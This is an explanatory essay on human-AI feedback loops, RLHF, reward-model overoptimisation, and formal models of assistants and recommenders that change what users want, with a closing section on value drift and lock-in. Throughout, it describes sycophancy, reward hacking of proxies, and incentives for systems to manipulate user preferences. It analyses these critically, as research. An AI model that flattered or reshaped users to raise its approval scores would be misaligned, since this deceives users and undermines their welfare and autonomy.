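# Human-AI feedback loops and the long-run trajectory of human welfare

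## How human-AI feedback loops work, and what long-run welfare means

A human-AI feedback loop is a cycle in which people's responses shape an AI system and the system's outputs shape people's later responses. Music services, online shops and news feeds have used such loops for years. Chat assistants extend them to more personal matters, since people now ask them about their relationships and hardest decisions. Whether these loops leave people better or worse off over decades depends on how they work and on what "better off" means.

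Suppose a café owner asks a chat assistant whether he should open a second branch, and it offers him two answers. In one, it works through his rent and concludes that he would probably run out of cash by winter. In the other, it praises the plan and mentions cash near the end. He picks the second. The company behind the assistant pools his choice with many thousands of others and uses them to train a separate model to predict which answers people will approve of. It then adjusts the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly, and the next version opens with praise a little more often. A year later, the café owner is so used to praise that a plain answer seems cold to him, and he marks it down. The assistant has helped change his feedback, but the company trains on it as if it were independent evidence of what he wants.

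Nobody in this story behaves badly, and the cycle has no built-in direction. If the second branch had failed and the owner had started to reward blunt answers, the same feedback would have made the assistant blunter and perhaps the owner more careful.

### How approval becomes training

To build a chat assistant, companies first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge. They then adjust how the model behaves, a stage called post-training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts, as a number, how much people will approve of an answer. In the reinforcement learning step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and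 training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn comparisons into scores. If two answers have scores R₁ and R₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)/β)), where β measures how noisy people's choices are. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and if the first score is higher by β, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

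Developers combine several reward signals in training. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists correctness, safety and whether users like an answer among those behind ChatGPT, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The source of the approval also matters. Paid annotators rate answers to strangers' questions, usually under written instructions, whereas users rate answers to their own questions and often know which answer they were hoping for. User feedback (thumbs up, heart reactions, the choice to return) also makes the feedback loop more direct, because it comes from people who have already been using the product. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update, and later judged that this had probably amplified the model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and praise users more than the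 facts or their interests warrant.

Engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, time spent and return visits, is a further step removed from people's welfare. Developers optimise it as a proxy, a measurable substitute for something they cannot measure directly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point out that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued conversation even when the user would benefit from less of it. They also give a technical reason why developers rely on proxies, which is that reduced regret or progress towards a goal appears weeks later, may never be measured, and is hard to attribute to one conversation. Approval data is available immediately and in large quantities, so developers train on that instead.

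Measuring over a longer period does not by itself solve this problem. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) note that platforms first built recommender systems (software that picks which posts, songs or products to show) to maximize clicks, and later turned to "long-term value". The platforms mostly measured that value as long-term retention, but a person can return to a product every day for five years and be worse off for it.

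### Why a proxy comes apart from its target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart stated an early version in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) traces the modern wording to Hoskin in 1996 and treats the over-optimisation of reward models as an instance of the law.

Among ordinary answers, approval and usefulness are correlated, because garbled or irrelevant answers score badly on both. Early training on approval therefore improves both. Once the bad answers are gone, some of the remaining ways to raise the score have nothing to do with usefulness. Optimizing for the highest score will find these, along with the reward model's mistakes.

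Gao and colleagues gave this a measurable shape. They let one fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, trained weaker proxy models on its preferences, and optimised against the proxies. As the optimised model moved further from its starting point, the gold reward first rose, roughly as the square root of the distance, and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data changes the picture. Write K for the distance that training may move the model (technically the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions), M for the number of comparisons, σ for the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p for the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Under their assumptions, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

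σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term in the minimum arises because a model that must stay close to its starting point can shift only so much probability onto rare, excellent answers. The logarithmic term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. The best available strategy is therefore to pick the winner among the answers compared, and the expected best of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws. With p set to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by less than 40%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation brings no further real improvement and risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

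Aouad and colleagues tested the form of the law with a large gold reward model, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the results closely. But the judge in these experiments was again a model, and its preferences stayed fixed, unlike the café owner's. This kind of theory describes how a system can fail to satisfy fixed preferences. In a feedback loop, the system may also change those preferences, and formal models of preference shift describe how.

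Developers have no general guarantee that a proxy is safe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates a result from Skalse and colleagues that, in any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is certain to be "unhackable", meaning that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true reward. A particular proxy may still work well enough over the range that developers actually use, and how often it does is an empirical question.

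### Four scales of loop

Feedback loops differ in what carries the effect from one turn to the next. Within a single conversation, only the text does. The assistant's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) stay fixed, but each reply builds on the earlier text, so a warm response to a strange idea becomes part of the material for the next response. Anderson and colleagues cite a press account of a user whose late-night speculation grew over days into an all-consuming story. The user's requests for a sanity check became part of the story too. This case shows that such a loop is possible, but not how common it is.

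Memory and personalisation sustain the feedback loop over months with one user. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* that AI systems increasingly recall a user's preferences, past decisions and emotional states across conversations. The company does not need to retrain the system for this to happen. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes how a system can shift its outputs towards a person whose information never appeared in its training data. The person also adapts, so it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned their tastes or formed them.

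Retraining extends the loop to a whole population. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) uses "coevolution" for the process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. In its central case, a recommender trains on users' choices and then influences their next choices, which feed the next round of training. The paper notes that RLHF creates a loop of this sort for language models, since human judgements shape the next model and that model influences later judgements. It distinguishes coevolution from "autophagy", in which models train on text that other models wrote. A person who never rates a response still receives the assistant that other people's approval produced. A product can even harm people who don't use it. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out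 of their driveways.

A simulation by Ensign and colleagues shows how such a loop can produce data that seem to support its own predictions. Each day, a program sent police to the districts with the highest predicted crime. Officers recorded crimes where they were sent, and those records went back into the program. It kept returning police to the same districts, until the pattern of crime in its data no longer resembled the historical one. Ensign and colleagues also proposed a fairly small correction to how discovered crimes count, which Pedreschi and colleagues, in their discussion of the simulation, take as a sign that modest design changes can matter a good deal.

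Yet researchers can observe little of the feedback loop on real platforms. Pedreschi and colleagues write that studies typically record what users chose but not what the system had just recommended, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their systems. They call for data on recommendations, users' reactions and retraining at each cycle of the loop. Without such data, researchers who see users' tastes narrow cannot tell how much the system caused the change and how much it was responding to it.

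Institutions form the slowest loop. Denton and colleagues describe workplaces where AI raises the expected speed and volume of work until a helpful tool becomes a practical necessity. Staffing and training are then adapted to its use. A worker who would prefer not to use the assistant can no longer easily stop, and her continued use looks like approval in the company's figures. The dependence may deepen where an institution hands decisions to self-operating systems, which carry out their next steps without a person approving each one. Evidence is thinnest at this scale, and much of what Denton and colleagues report there is other researchers' warnings.

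### Three accounts of welfare

Anyone who calls one of these loops harmful is assuming some view of what is good for people. Philosophers usually sort such views into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant experience and lacks pain. Desire theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theories hold that goods such as friendship or knowledge benefit a person even if they can't be reduced to her pleasures or wants.

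The choice of welfare theory changes how we judge the same findings. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic assistants with neutral and challenging ones and found no difference in affective well-being, roughly how good or bad people felt, so a hedonist may see little harm. Participants still preferred the sycophantic assistant when they could choose among the three styles, which counts in its favour under a simple desire theory. But it also made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying, which is a possible loss under an objective list theory that includes friendship.

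Feedback loops pose a special difficulty for desire theories, because a desire can be satisfied either by changing the world to fit it or by changing the desire to fit the world. The philosophical paper *The Desire Machine* imagines a device that alters a person's brain so that she wants everything that actually happens. She becomes apathetic, but because all her desires are satisfied, a plain desire theory implies that she is very well off. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu, who defends the desire theory, describes a less extreme version of the problem. The theory seems to be neutral between satisfying a desire someone already has and replacing it with an equally strong one that is then satisfied. A product that trained its users to want what was cheap to supply would be replacing their desires in this way.

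Perhaps one could judge the change by the person's own preferences, but it is hard to decide which ones. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a person who could lead life A or life B, and whose scores for both depend on which she is leading. Living A, she scores A at 0 and B at −2. Living B, she scores A at 8 and B at 6. She prefers A either way, so A seems better for her. Yet she would view B favourably while living it and be indifferent to A while living it, so B seems good for her and A does not. Both lines of reasoning sound right, but they contradict each other. Bykvist rejects the first and holds that what counts is how a person feels about a life while leading it.

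That rule is uncomfortable for judging an AI product, because a product would pass if it made people fond of whatever life it gave them. But Bykvist assumes that the desires are already rational, autonomous and authentic, so a desire theorist can try to disqualify the ones a product has implanted. The theorist then needs a test, other than people's satisfaction, for which changes of desire are legitimate. *The Desire Machine* proposes weighting each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how desirable its object really is for that person, and concedes that this abandons a purely subjective view. Objective lists avoid the problem but face the familiar complaint that someone has to write the list and people may not want what is on it.

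### Harm that fades and harm that lasts

The long-run trajectory is the path of human welfare over decades and generations, as distinct from temporary gains and losses. A week of flattery from a chatbot may have no effect a month later. But a student who lets an assistant do the exercises may never acquire the skill, and a profession that stops training juniors may later have nobody able to teach them.

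Suppose each turn of a loop adds a harm of size h, and a share r of the accumulated harm survives into the next turn. If r is below 1, the total levels off at h/(1 − r), which is twice h when r is 0.5 and twenty times h when r is 0.95. If r equals 1, the harm grows by h every turn. If r is above 1, the harm compounds, because existing harm produces more. Five turns after the loop stops, about 3% of the accumulated harm remains when r is 0.5, and about 77% when r is 0.95. The same arithmetic applies to benefits.

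No single value of r will describe real harms, and r probably differs between scales. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days of release, so the model's side of that loop was easy to reverse, but the withdrawal did not also reset what users had come to expect. The human side is even harder to assess across generations, because people who grew up with a technology judge it by desires it helped to form. Their contentment is therefore weaker evidence of their welfare than it seems. Arguments about value drift (values shifting without anyone choosing it) and lock-in (values becoming very hard to change) concern cases where r is close to or above 1.

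Studies therefore need to estimate h, to show whether the loop harms people now, and r, to show whether the harm would last. A well-run experiment of a few weeks can estimate h, but it may not be able to estimate r, because a harm that fades within months and one that outlasts the participants' lives can look the same when the experiment ends.

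## Formal models of AI that can change what its users want

Unlike an experiment that lasts a few weeks, a mathematical model can follow changes in what people want over any number of turns, but the results hold only under the model's assumptions. Computer scientists have used such models to work out when training would favour a system that changes what its users want, and how that depends on whose preferences the developers count.

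### Why changing the user can pay

Developers may score a recommender on how well it predicts users' clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this score can rise because the predictions improve or because the users become easier to predict. They call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's incoming data that its own behaviour causes. An assistant's approval score can likewise rise because its answers improve or because the person scoring them becomes easier to please.

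An invented example shows when the second route yields more reward. A user approves of honest answers, and each gets a reward of 0.6. An influencing answer, perhaps flattery that she finds a little cloying, gets only 0.4, but it moves her into a state in which every later turn gets 0.9. Honesty yields more reward over one turn (0.6 to 0.4), but influence yields more over two (1.3 to 1.2) and over five (4.0 to 3.0). Influence gets 0.2 less on the first turn and 0.3 more on every later turn, so which strategy gets more reward depends on how many later turns the training counts.

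Developers often discount later rewards instead of stopping at a fixed turn, multiplying each reward by a factor γ for every turn of delay. In this example, influencing the user then earns a higher total reward than honesty whenever γ is above 0.4. The incentive to influence people can exist even where the change in them fades quickly. If the change wore off after one turn, a system could repeat the influencing answer every other turn and still average 0.65, against 0.6 for honesty.

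All these totals count the approval the user gives at the time. Suppose her original preferences value each later turn on the influenced path at only 0.2. By those preferences, that path is worth 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.2 over five turns, while honesty is worth 3.0. The company's records would include the 4.0 but not the 1.2.

### Early results with recommenders

Krueger and colleagues say a system has an incentive whenever some behaviour would raise its score, even if the system has no plan to raise it. The incentive is hidden as long as the learning method does not lead to that behaviour more often than chance would. They wanted to know what makes a hidden incentive start to affect behaviour.

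In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But predicting above 0.5 for the first number makes the second less variable on the next round, and so easier to predict. Ordinary training did not exploit this, because it adjusted the predictions only to reduce the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had happened to make the second number less variable now had smaller errors, so the outer loop could favour them, and some learners behaved quite differently even though the measure of success had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Since the researchers had built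 drift into that simulation, the result concerns what amplifies drift and cannot show that real recommenders cause it. Rotating the learners between separate environments, so that none could benefit from its earlier influence, fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the recommender.

Two years later, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied induced preference shifts, the changes in users' preferences that a recommender causes. They simulated users whose preferences changed according to an existing theory. A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement pushed a whole cohort's preferences towards the same point. A myopic recommender, which counted only the immediate response, had a weaker effect of the same kind. Under random recommendations, which the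 researchers used to represent having no recommender, the same users' preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

A model fitted to past interaction records could predict these preference shifts almost as well as one with access to the true dynamics. So a company could, in principle, estimate a shift before release, and proposed constraints on preference influence build on that possibility. But these users were simulated too, and the researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

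### The dynamic-reward model

Engineers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function itself change. Their dynamic-reward model adds to the state of the world, s, a state of the person, θ. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which gives the score that the person in that state would assign to any step. The model then needs a rule for the probabilities of what comes next:

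T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Here a is the system's action, and s′ and θ′ are the next states of the world and the person. Because θ′ depends on a, the system can change the standard by which the person judges it. The person's state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning rewards from human feedback cannot cleanly separate the three.

Treating θ as another fact about the world turns the problem back into an ordinary decision process, but only once somebody has resolved the original difficulty of deciding which θ should be used to score each step.

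The paper's main example concerns Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy content or leave him alone. At first, Bob scores a turn with the content at −100 and a turn without it at 10. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores a turn with it at 100 and a turn without it at −100. If the assistant stops showing it, he reverts. When each turn is scored by his preferences at the time, showing him the content totals 0 over two turns, and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three turns, the totals are 100 and 30. No policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by both of Bob's reward functions. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

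Under one formal definition, a policy influences a person if her reward function develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it has this effect, even as a side effect. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because it is difficult to say what "doing nothing" means for a chat assistant that someone already consults daily. Researchers who study social feeds have the same problem, and have used a chronological feed, random recommendations or no platform at all as the baseline.

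A theorem in the paper generalises the invented example to finite models in which a person has two possible states and cannot return from the second to the first. If some policy earns higher long-run average approval after the change than any policy can earn without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises momentary approval will change the person. In the invented example, the averages are 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it.

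### Whose preferences should score the outcome

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in which preferences they count. The table applies them to the five-turn example, assuming that honest answers would not have changed the user's preferences and that, once her preferences had changed, she would look back and value the influencing answer at 0.9 too.

| Objective | Preferences that score the turns | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
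|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each turn | Influence, 4.0 to 3.0 | Pays for moving people into states that give higher scores |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Influence, 4.5 to 3.0 | Gives her earlier views no weight |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Honesty, 3.0 to 1.2 | Can freeze early preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Honesty, 3.0 to 1.2 | Gives up on improving her preferences beyond that course |
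| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each turn, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Honesty | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for one turn | Honesty, 0.6 to 0.4 | Misses delayed costs |
| Privileged reward | One set that developers select as correct | Depends on the selection | Somebody must justify the selection |
| Unanimous improvement | Every set she could come to hold | Honesty | Often permits only inaction |

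Real-time reward describes recommenders that use reinforcement learning fairly well, since clicks come from users as they are when they click. It also has a serious defence, which is that if the changed user really does get more out of each turn, perhaps the system ought to change her. But this assumes that scores from different states of a person are on one scale and can be added up, which philosophers and economists dispute. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where adding them gives a strange result. In one state, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the other, she scores them at 25 and 20. Over five turns, constant inaction earns 25, while influence on the first four turns and inaction on the last earns 85. The objective therefore favours influencing her, even though she prefers inaction in both states.

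Final reward is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. In the invented example, however, it favours influence even over a single turn, because the user values the influencing answer at 0.9 by the time she judges it.

Under initial reward, nothing the system does to the person can alter the standard, but this objective has other faults. Charlie, another of the paper's characters, uses a therapy chatbot that developers trained on his initial preferences. If he began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Initial reward can also move a person away from the preferences it serves. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system serving his initial ambition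 would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, although he would then score every turn at −10. Natural-shifts reward would do the same, because without the system Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet.

One cautious objective, unanimous improvement (ParetoUD in the paper), accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other can improve on under one reward function without doing worse under another. This allows some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, but in every state would prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage either. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

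The researchers conclude that each of the eight objectives either allows influence that people may not want or rules out too much. They acknowledge that their examples are simple. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people.

### Users whose preferences conflict

People can also want incompatible things at the same moment, and a system may serve the wrong one without changing what they want. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2024), where the user has an impulsive side and a considered side, which psychologists call system 1 and system 2. In Shirali's restatement (*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, 2025), the considered side decides whether to start on some content and the impulsive side decides how long to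 continue.

In the simplest version, the impulsive side stops with a fixed probability α after each step, so a session lasts 1/α steps on average. If α is 0.1 for celebrity gossip and 0.5 for a language lesson, the user stays for an average of ten steps of gossip but only two of the lesson. A platform that treats engagement as value will score the gossip five times as high, even if the user's considered side prefers the lesson. As Carroll and colleagues summarise the result, Kleinberg and his co-authors show that optimising engagement alone will often not be enough to guarantee users' welfare.

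Shirali asks what such a user would have to do to steer the system towards her considered interests. His main case has two kinds of content. The tempting kind holds everyone's attention longer, but this user gets more from the other kind. The system maximises engagement and infers what sort of user she is from whether she engages with what it offers. Since many other users do prefer the tempting content, the system offers her that first. If she refuses, she gets nothing on that turn, but the system learns what sort of user she is and switches to the other kind.

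Let the tempting content be worth r(a) to her and the better content r(b), and let γ be the factor by which she discounts each later turn. Refusing pays if γ·r(b) is greater than r(a). Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of turns ahead she takes into account. It has to exceed

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

If the better content is worth 1 and the tempting content 0.5, she must look more than two turns ahead. If the tempting content is worth 0.8, she must look more than five turns ahead, and if it is worth 0.95, more than twenty. Tempting content is therefore hardest to steer away from when it is nearly as good as the alternative. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead takes the tempting content every time and loses the difference in value on every turn, so in effect the system has aligned her with its objective.

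Here the user has to accept a small loss in order to change the system, the reverse of the invented example. The café owner who grew used to praise would have to turn down answers he enjoys for long enough to change the system. Shirali cites empirical evidence from two other groups that users do adapt their behaviour to influence later recommendations. He also finds that if enough others share a user's interests, the system offers that user the better content from the start.

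A platform could shorten the required horizon by adding a button that signals disinterest and takes the user a little effort to press. She can then signal what she wants without giving up the tempting content. Suppose the tempting content is worth 0.8 to her and holds her twice as long as the better content, and the effort of pressing the button is 0.1. The required horizon falls from 5 turns to 3.5. If the tempting content instead holds her ten times as long, the horizon falls only to 4.65, even with the effort reduced to 0.01. Under Shirali's formula, the button therefore helps less when the tempting content has a stronger pull on attention.

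The model behind these results optimistically assumes that users know what each item is worth to them. It also assumes that the system already knows how each type of user behaves and that a user's interests stay fixed throughout a session. If the system could also change what a user's considered side values, she would no longer have a fixed goal to guide her choices.

### How far ahead training looks

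In the invented example, influencing the user does not increase reward over one turn, so the training horizon matters a great deal. According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF for language models in 2024 generally optimised only for approval of the next response. Most deployed recommenders were also myopic in form. The researchers knew of no common practice of training assistants on a user's turn-by-turn ratings across a whole conversation, the set-up closest to real-time reward.

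A one-turn horizon gives less protection than it seems to, because some influence works within the turn. A rater reads an answer before judging it, so flattery, an air of authority or the omission of an awkward fact can alter the judgement that produces the score. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy can be understood this way. Strictly, the incentive is to influence the rater, who is not the eventual user when paid annotators do the rating.

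Optimizing over a short horizon can also cause harm. Clickbait raises the chance of a click today but erodes the user's trust in later recommendations. A system optimized only for the next click will keep serving it, while one optimized over a longer horizon has an incentive to stop. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon therefore removes the incentive for some kinds of harmful influence but creates an incentive for others. Carroll and colleagues find no horizon length that is safe in general.

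Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their systems optimise. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in that session. The system chose only one step at a time, but its predictions reflected what usually followed, including its own later recommendations and users' responses to them. The company could then release the system, collect new data, update the predictions and repeat. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle amounts to a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the behaviour that long-horizon training would produce. In practice, predictions are noisy, users and content keep changing, and platforms filter their recommendations in other ways, so nobody knows how much of this effect remains.

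The same reasoning may apply to assistants. Suppose a company trains every version on single replies, then compares several versions and keeps the one with the highest three-month user retention. That selection is an outer loop, much like the one in population-based training, and its effective horizon is closer to three months than to one reply. This is an inference from the formal models, and training experiments are needed to test whether language models pick up such incentives.

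### Endorsement as a test of preference change

An incentive to change people does not make every change bad. Teachers and therapists change what people want, often because those people asked for help doing so. Krueger and colleagues say they would not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

The dynamic-reward model alone cannot distinguish these changes from manipulation. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch when her AI trainer could nudge her to work out. She does not want the nudge while tired, but once energised she favours it, even for future occasions when she will be tired and object. Carroll and colleagues gave her case the same states, actions and scores as Bob's. Most people would probably mind the nudge much less than the conspiracy content, but a rule that uses only the mathematical structure has to treat the two alike.

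One answer is to judge a change by whether the person would endorse it. In 2019 the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge can produce that favourable judgement, and suggested asking for agreement both before and after. In the invented example, the changed user approves of the influenced path, but the original user values it at 1.2 against 3.0, so the change fails Pettigrew's test. Bob's conversion also fails, but unfortunately so does Diana's workout. Strictly requiring prior agreement also excludes changes whose value a person can see only after undergoing them, such as some kinds of education.

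Diana's case looks easier if someone asks her on a calm morning whether she wants nudges in the evening. This approach relies on reflective endorsement, which gives a considered judgement more weight than a passing mood. It helps when one judgement is clearly more considered than the other, but often neither is. Alice, another character in the paper, tells her assistant for health reasons to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The second request may be a lapse, or she may have decided on reflection that the rule was making her miserable. Philosophers have proposed appealing to what a person would want if she were fully informed, impartial and calm. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can actually reach that state, so developers cannot collect feedback from people in it.

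The harder problem is that the system can influence the endorsement too. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will say that he wants to remain one, so retraining the system on fresh feedback may not undo the change. The assistant can also influence prior agreement if it has already helped form the views behind it. A series of small changes may pass Pettigrew's test at every step, with the person approving just before and just after each one, and still leave her with preferences she would have rejected at the start. Comparing her final preferences with those at every earlier stage would catch this, but it would make the test excessively cautious, as unanimous improvement is.

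A user's endorsement of a change in what they want is better evidence that the change was good when the endorsement is partly independent of the AI system. A company could ask people what they want from an assistant before they start using it, and ask again after they have used it and then spent some weeks without it. Neither answer would settle whether a change was good, but a person who still endorses the change after a break gives stronger evidence than one who clicks a thumbs-up during a conversation.

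## Arguments that feedback could shift or freeze human values

One person can stop using an assistant for a few weeks and reconsider how it has changed what she wants. A whole society cannot easily do this, because most of the people she might compare herself with use the same few systems. Writers who think about whole populations fear two opposite outcomes. In value drift, many small influences change people's values in ways nobody chose. In lock-in, systems trained on people's past values keep reflecting those values back to them, and moral change slows or stops.

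### How one loop can do either

Small influences on people's values add up to drift when they keep the same direction, even if nobody intends that direction. For example, a population's average view of some moral question might start at 0 on a scale. In each cycle, a company trains an assistant on what people say, and people then move towards what the assistant tells them. If the assistant returns their average view with a tilt of 0.01, perhaps because pleasing answers to this question happen to lean one way, and nothing opposes the tilt, the population moves by 1 over a hundred cycles. If the tilt instead varies at random between +0.01 and −0.01, the typical movement is only about 0.1, because most of the steps cancel out.

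People also learn from their own lives, which can limit drift. If experience undoes 5% of the accumulated shift in each cycle, the shift produced by the same tilt levels off at 0.2.

If there is no tilt but circumstances change so that people's experience favours a view of 1, an assistant that still returns the old average pulls them back towards 0. The stronger its pull, the longer they stay there. The same loop can therefore produce drift or stagnation, depending on whether the assistant's errors share a direction, how much people learn independently of it, and how quickly it detects that they have changed. It can also produce both in turn, if a population drifts to a new position and then gets stuck.

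Values have always changed under new media, which is an obvious objection to these arguments. Printing, radio and television all altered what people believed and admired, and few would want to undo all of it. This is a good reason not to treat change itself as harm, but it is less relevant to feedback loops. A printed book does not change in response to its reader. Newspapers and broadcasters did respond to sales and ratings, but slowly, and they gave everyone the same edition. An assistant can adapt to one person within a conversation. Many earlier media also competed with sources they had barely influenced, such as a rival paper or an older relative. A model can help estimate how much that independence matters.

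### When a group mistakes its echo for evidence

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) trace lock-in to double counting. A user tells an assistant what she thinks, the company trains the assistant on it, and the assistant later repeats a version of it to her. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The company then treats her stronger opinion as new evidence about the world.

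In their model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. On every turn, each person takes a measurement that is noisy but right on average. She combines her own measurements with the AI system's current estimate, and the system combines everyone's estimates into a new one. People do not talk to one another. Each estimate has a precision, the reciprocal of its variance, which expresses how confident its holder is. The system multiplies each person's stated precision by a weight λ₁, and each person multiplies the system's by a weight λ₂. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other party, and a weight of 1 means trusting its estimate as much as one's own.

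If everyone updates by Bayes' rule but wrongly assumes that the other estimates are independent, the group is certain never to settle on the true value when

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

If the product is 1 or less, the group converges on the truth.

Suppose an AI system has a hundred users, both weights are 0.12, and the system holds one unit of confidence, equal to one measurement. Each user adopts 0.12 of a unit from the system. The system then takes back 0.12 of that from each user, for a total of 1.44 units, although nobody has learned anything. After twenty such round trips, the original unit counts as almost 1,500, while each person's own measurements over the same period have added only about 40, so new evidence can hardly move the group. With both weights at 0.09, each round trip returns only 0.81 of a unit. The group still becomes overconfident because it counts the evidence about five times,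 but the repeated contributions shrink and new measurements outweigh them. The threshold for a hundred users is 0.1 on each side, so lock-in can occur even if people and the system discount each other's confidence almost tenfold.

The product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ acts like the survival rate r in the arithmetic of lasting harm, where total harm levels off if r is below 1 and compounds if r is above 1. The theorem shows that the group's final estimate will be wrong, but not that it will be badly wrong. The estimate freezes near what the early measurements suggested, which may already be close to the truth if a hundred people took them with unbiased instruments. The danger is greater when people start with a shared error or when the right answer later changes.

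The result also depends heavily on how λ₁ changes as the group grows. If λ₁ stayed constant, a system with a million users would need almost no trust to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to shrink with group size. If the system averaged its users, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning people would have to trust the system more than themselves. The main question is therefore whether training treats a million ratings as a million independent pieces of evidence or as something closer to one.

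The result also holds if trust varies between people and changes slowly, as long as the combined product stays safely above 1. But the same equations imply that if the product fell below 1 and stayed there, the inflated confidence would decay, new measurements would eventually prevail, and the lock-in would end.

The condition suggests that competition between AI systems protects people if it keeps sources of evidence separate. If the hundred users are split evenly between two systems and both weights stay at 0.12, the product for each system falls from 1.44 to 0.72, below the threshold. But if all hundred consult both systems and divide their trust equally between them, the product is 1.44 again, because each system learns what the other has taught the users. Rival companies would also provide less protection if they trained on similar conversations or on text written by one another's products.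 Giving everyone a personal assistant doesn't remove the danger either, since Qiu and colleagues point out that it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

### Simulated groups and real conversations

The equations describe estimates of a number, so Qiu and colleagues also simulated beliefs expressed in ordinary language. They used the language model GPT-4.1-Nano to play a hundred agents and an "authority". The agents were given opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline would be good for young people and whether public discussion had become stupider since Donald Trump was first elected in 2016. In each round, the agents consulted the authority, which they took to be an expert but which only summarised their own opinions. A stronger language model then placed each agent's opinion on a scale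 from 0 to 1.

On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9 across eight runs. In one case, a group that started in two camps, with an average near 0.5, was tightly clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Simple averaging would have left the group in the middle, so something else moved it, possibly a tendency of language models to favour popular opinions. In the terms of the earlier example, the group drifted and then locked in.

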